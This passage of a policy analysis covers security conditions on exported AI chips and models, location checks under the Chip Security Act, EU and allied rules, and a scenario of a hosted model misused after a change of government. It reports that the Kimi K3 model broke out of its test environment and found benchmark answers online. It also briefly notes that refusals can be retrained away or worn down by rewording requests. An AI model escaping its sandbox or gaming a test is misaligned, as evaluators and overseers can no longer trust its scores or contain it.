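| American-run data centre abroad | The operator, and American officials through it | Closed accounts for customers, fines for the operator |
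| Access over the internet | The provider | A closed account, within minutes |
| Weights handed over | Only the holder can see how it uses them | Damages under a contract, and almost nothing for open weights |

One advantage of transferring a model's weights is that the government buying it can test the exact file it will run. British telecom inspectors, by contrast, spent years trying to confirm that the code they had read was the code in the network. A hosted model is also harder to test, because the provider can replace it overnight, and any earlier test results were then for a different model.

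### Security terms for licensed data centres

The most detailed American conditions were in an appendix to the diffusion rule of January 2025. They applied to "validated end users", companies that officials had vetted in advance and then allowed to import chips in bulk. When Washington opened this route to data centres a few months earlier, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country would also have to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure".

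According to the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, published, an approved company had to:

- meet the security standard that the American government sets for cloud systems holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an accredited outside assessor certifying this every year
- have "no windows" in the areas that held the servers, and either round-the-clock patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response
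- count its advanced chips twice a year, including any it had lost, damaged or resold
- have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips"
- keep records for five years and let American officials audit them
- make sure that nobody used the technology for "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance", among other abuses
- show that it no longer depended on advanced chips from Chinese companies or on telecom equipment that the American regulator had blacklisted, which includes Huawei's and ZTE's.

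The last requirement would have connected the two campaigns directly, because a company that wanted American AI chips in bulk would have had to give up Huawei equipment.

The rules on model weights were unusually precise. A data centre had to keep the weights of the most advanced closed models on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection that could reach the weights. If someone could copy the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed set of functions. For a one-terabyte model, this stricter rule would begin at about 63 kilobytes a second, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

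Officials could have punished a breach by revoking the company's status and refusing it more chips, whereas British telecom inspections for a long time carried no threat of a penalty.

The terms were mainly meant to prevent theft, smuggling and use by hostile armed forces, and did little about how the models behaved. They required logs of how customers used AI services, but no tests for dangerous abilities and no safeguards against misuse, such as a customer asking for help with a cyberattack. They also exempted the "intentional publication of model weights", so a developer could post a closed model's weights on the internet even though a company holding the same file had to guard it behind windowless walls.

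The government did not enforce the diffusion rule, so no data centre had to prove under threat of punishment that it met these terms. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review in February 2026, describing it as a more streamlined way to allow secure use of American AI abroad, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The November rule on remote access mostly extends licence requirements, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

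Officials can attach security terms to each licence, as they did for G42 and Humain in the Gulf. But American law generally keeps licence details confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the terms with the 2025 list. Another government negotiating for chips cannot easily find out what the Emiratis agreed to, and researchers cannot judge whether the terms are strict.

An expiry date, like the one on G42's permission to buy chips without a licence, is an effective penalty because Washington can decline to renew the permission without proving a breach. For the same reason, the buyer has little assurance that good behaviour will be enough for renewal.

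### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced chips have been moved to unauthorized locations. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists the options as on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, "ping-based location verification", or another method the department approves.

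In a ping-based check, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler could not make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur without extracting the secret code it uses to answer.

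The method is usually accurate enough to tell countries apart. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would separate Malaysia from China, but parts of the Malaysian state of Johor are less than 20 miles from Singapore. A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely. A version that Huizenga (2026), a Michigan congressman, offered in June refers to chips illegally "diverted or accessed", which suggests that its drafters had noticed this gap.

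The industry has been inconsistent about whether this is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said the company's staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that Nvidia never put this in writing.

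The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, the bill was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal calls him the last lawmaker whose approval was needed (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the location requirement will probably become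 law.

The Chip Security Act's requirement may not be strict. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable". The text also provides for "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do, so that owners can't hide violations beforehand. This is a fair criticism of audits, but it matters less if the department chooses automatic location checks, which can happen every day.

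The bill also does not require anything that would hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to a clause quoted in *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund. A chip that failed a check because it was in the wrong country would therefore keep working while officials investigated. This makes the checks easier for foreign buyers to accept, especially after the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models.

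Without waiting for a law to require it, Nvidia said on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to install its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date. A new head of compliance will report to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. Three days after the announcement, Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

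### Usage policies and the export packages

Conditions on what a model may do come mostly from the companies that make it. The large American developers have usage policies that forbid customers from using their models to write malicious software, develop weapons or carry out certain kinds of surveillance. A developer can enforce its policy when the model runs on its own servers.

Safety conditions in the licence of an open-weight model are nearly unenforceable. Meta's policy for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military tool on one of them. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off and had no realistic way to sue the Chinese army.

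The American government could have filled the gap through its programme of export packages, since it promotes the packages abroad and can therefore set terms for them. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked in the Federal Register what conditions, beyond existing law, companies should meet to get federal help, and whether the programme should promote technical standards abroad. It received 238 comments.

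The call for proposals that followed in April 2026 focused on cybersecurity. According to the International Trade Administration, applicants had to describe "the privacy and security measures" in their package and the American standards, or comparable ones, the measures would meet. The notice names two sets of standards from NIST, the American standards agency, both for protecting computer systems. It does not require tests for dangerous abilities, monitoring for misuse or reports of incidents. Officials may take "other risk-mitigation considerations" into account, so they could favour a package that included these safeguards, but applicants would have no particular reason to offer them.

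This was probably a missed opportunity. Leading American developers already test their models and monitor their services, so requiring each package to include a summary of those tests and a contact for reporting incidents would have added little cost. It would also have given foreign ministries something to compare with a Chinese offer.

### European rules and government testing

The EU has more legal power over AI models than its voluntary 5G toolbox gave it over telecom suppliers. The AI Act is binding in every member state, and the European Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models. Those rules also cover foreign developers that offer models in the EU.

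Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, respect copyright rules and publish a summary of the training data. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American diffusion rule, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce any risks found, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

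A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains in detail how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the law and find another way to show that it complies.

EU enforcement works best against a company with customers and revenue in Europe. A fine based on turnover is a serious threat to Microsoft, but much less of one to a small foreign laboratory that gives its model away and sells nothing in the EU. An order to withdraw open weights would also not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

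The law also does not easily cover people who alter a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The American data-centre terms similarly let operators retrain an advanced model without special permission if they used no more than 25 percent of the original computing power. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of either amount. Both rules measure the computing power used to modify a model, which is easy to define but a poor guide to whether the result is dangerous.

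Other allies rely more on testing than on law. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models, some before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers, but it can't stop a release. Japan's institute has mainly published guides to evaluating models. In January 2025, India announced an institute that divides its work among universities and other partners.

South Korea has an AI safety institute and an AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The act imposes safety duties on developers of very large models and requires larger foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), which is negligible for a company selling to a whole country, and the government promised not to collect any fines for at least a year.

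A government can use its purchasing to give its institute some influence without passing a new law. Even if it has no legal power over a foreign developer, it could refuse to buy any model that the institute had not tested, and require a new test when the supplier replaced the model.

Tests can mislead. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 broke out of its closed test environment and found the answers to a benchmark online. An institute that looked only at the score would have misjudged the model.

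### A safeguard that travels with the weights

The next version of that model is a good example of what a developer can do before it gives up control. When the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training but kept general programming skills. It said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

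Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts, on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. When Moonshot published the weights in November, every copy retained this effect without buyers having to agree to any conditions, whereas a classifier on the company's servers would not have been included with the weights.

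But filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's improvement over its predecessor, or 9.5 of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking, so a developer can't completely remove a model's hacking ability and keep its programming skill. The base model may also be part of the reason. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro on its Kimi site as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the new model probably retained whatever K3 had learned about cyberattacks.

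Someone with the weights can also restore the missing material by training the model on it. That takes expertise, computing power and suitable examples, which will stop an amateur but not a national intelligence agency. An attacker can avoid this work by downloading DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. If only one developer filters out this material, most of the benefit disappears, and defenders who wanted to use Kimi to find flaws in their own software get a slightly worse tool.

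Filtering would be more effective if every developer of leading open models did it from the start of training. China's government may be moving toward this. A week before the release, it proposed banning exports of technology for generating malware with AI, and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft leaves unclear whether a general-purpose open-weight model would count as such a tool.

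### Does competition strip conditions away?

Safety conditions on exported AI systems may drive buyers away. If two suppliers offer similar products and only one requires audits and reports and forbids some uses, many buyers will choose the other. Exporters know this and lobby against conditions, and a government that measures success by sales will listen to them.

Some of the American record supports this. Companies objected to the diffusion rule, and its repeal also removed its detailed security terms. Shortly before the repeal was announced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion" seemed the right way to think about the problem, though he added that some guardrails should remain (Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025)). The export programme that followed set requirements for cybersecurity but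 none for dangerous model behaviour. The House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act with longer deadlines than the first version, and Rehman guesses that this was due to pressure from the chip industry.

The events of 2026 are harder to fit into this pattern. Although competition with China was at least as intense as the year before, Washington added licence requirements, Congress moved towards compulsory location checks, and Nvidia announced tracking it had long avoided. Anxiety about smuggling drove all three changes. Even Moonshot, which competes on price and openness, accepted a lower score on one of its own tests.

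Safety conditions on exported AI weaken where the buyer has a good substitute. G42 let Microsoft audit it because nobody else could supply enough advanced chips. An ordinary company choosing a model can download Qwen or Kimi without answering any questions, so an American open-weight model with burdensome terms would lose users. Exporters can attach strict conditions to chips while they are scarce, but most safeguards on models will have to be ones that the buyer barely notices.

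Competition between the United States and China strengthens export conditions aimed at the rival and probably weakens the others. Washington has been quite willing to annoy customers to keep chips from China, but much less willing to do so to prevent a model from helping criminals in the customer's own country.

### Can safety be a selling point?

CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would help American companies sell more. Without such checks, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser export rules, which lead to more smuggling. Officials could approve more exports if they could confirm where the chips were. A Malaysian data centre that now needs a licence would therefore have a reason to welcome the checks.

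Foreign support for tracking depends on officials keeping their side of the bargain. Malaysia's re-export permits did not keep it off the list of countries that need licences. Other countries would accept tracking much more readily if the department promised that, for example, a data centre with two years of clean reports could expand without a new licence.

Some safeguards directly benefit the buyer. A bank, for example, gains when its supplier protects its data, keeps thieves out and makes fewer mistakes. Moonshot evidently sees this benefit, since it advertised that K3.1 Pro made false claims in 8.3 percent of cases on the company's own stress test, down from 23.4 percent for K3. Buyers will pay for such safeguards, as they pay for reliability in other products.

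Safeguards against misuse mostly protect people other than the buyer. If a model refuses to help attack a power station, the power company and its customers benefit, and they may be in another country. The buyer mainly notices the harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake, so it has little incentive to demand safeguards. Telecom operators similarly had little incentive to demand secure equipment, because they would have borne only part of the damage from a compromised network.

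Misuse safeguards will rarely win a sale unless somebody gives the buyer a reason to care about them. A ministry has some reason to care if it would be blamed for a scandal. So does a company that has to comply with the EU's AI Act, because its supplier's documentation makes compliance easier. An American developer that had passed a test run by an institute of the buyer's government would have a real advantage in such a sale, at least until its competitors passed too.

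### A model in an ally's data centre after a change of government

Suppose an American developer offers its model to an allied country's ministries. The model runs on American chips in a local company's data centre. The chip licence has terms like those of 2025, the developer's usage policy forbids political surveillance, and the developer's staff manage the service remotely. This arrangement works for two years, until an election brings in a government that wants to track its critics.

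The new interior ministry first uses the model to compile files on journalists. The developer's monitoring detects this, and the developer closes the ministry's account. In this case the service's safeguards work, and the health ministry is unaffected.

The government responds with a law, presented as a privacy measure, that forbids foreigners to see official requests. The privacy concern may be valid, since many democracies would be uneasy about an American company reading their ministries' messages. The developer has to run the service without monitoring or withdraw it. If it stays, the usage policy still formally applies, but nobody outside the government can tell whether the ministry has opened another account under a different name. The weights have not changed, so the model will still refuse some requests, but officials can try different wordings until one works.

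If the developer decides to withdraw, the host government can order the local company to hand over the servers. Whether the government gets usable weights depends on decisions made years earlier. The developer may have encrypted the stored weights and kept the keys abroad, so that each server has to request a key when it starts. In that case, officials who unplug a server and take it away get only encrypted files. A running server is a greater risk because it has already decrypted the weights, and a skilled team might copy them unless the chip also encrypts its memory. If the team succeeds, the developer has in effect exported its weights to a government it does not trust, and that government can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

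The government can still use the chips to run a Chinese open-weight model and continue compiling its files. A location check would find nothing wrong, because the chips have not moved, and the Chip Security Act would not require them to have an off switch. If the chips last five years, the government has three years of use left.

Washington's remaining penalties are slower. It can revoke the data centre's status, refuse more chips and end the agreement between the two governments. Under the 2025 terms, ending the agreement could have removed access for every approved company in the country. These penalties would seriously harm a country planning to expand its data centres, but they might matter little to a government that wanted a few thousand chips for surveillance and already had them.

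With access over the internet, the developer could have closed the account and left nothing behind. If it had handed over the weights, it would have lost control immediately and might never have heard about the files. Hosting in the ally's own data centre falls between the two, and it protects against a hostile government only if the developer holds the keys and can withdraw. Those same powers made allies nervous in June 2026. The contract could limit them by requiring the developer to suspend only the offending account at first, and by having an auditor trusted by both sides read the logs instead of the developer's staff. The host would then know what could get it cut off, and its hospitals would have some time to switch to another model.

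A new government in Washington could also drop the conditions. After the last change of president, officials abandoned the 2025 terms within four months. To keep the surveillance ban or the annual security certificate, an ally would have needed to write them into its own contract with the supplier, where a new US administration could not remove them.
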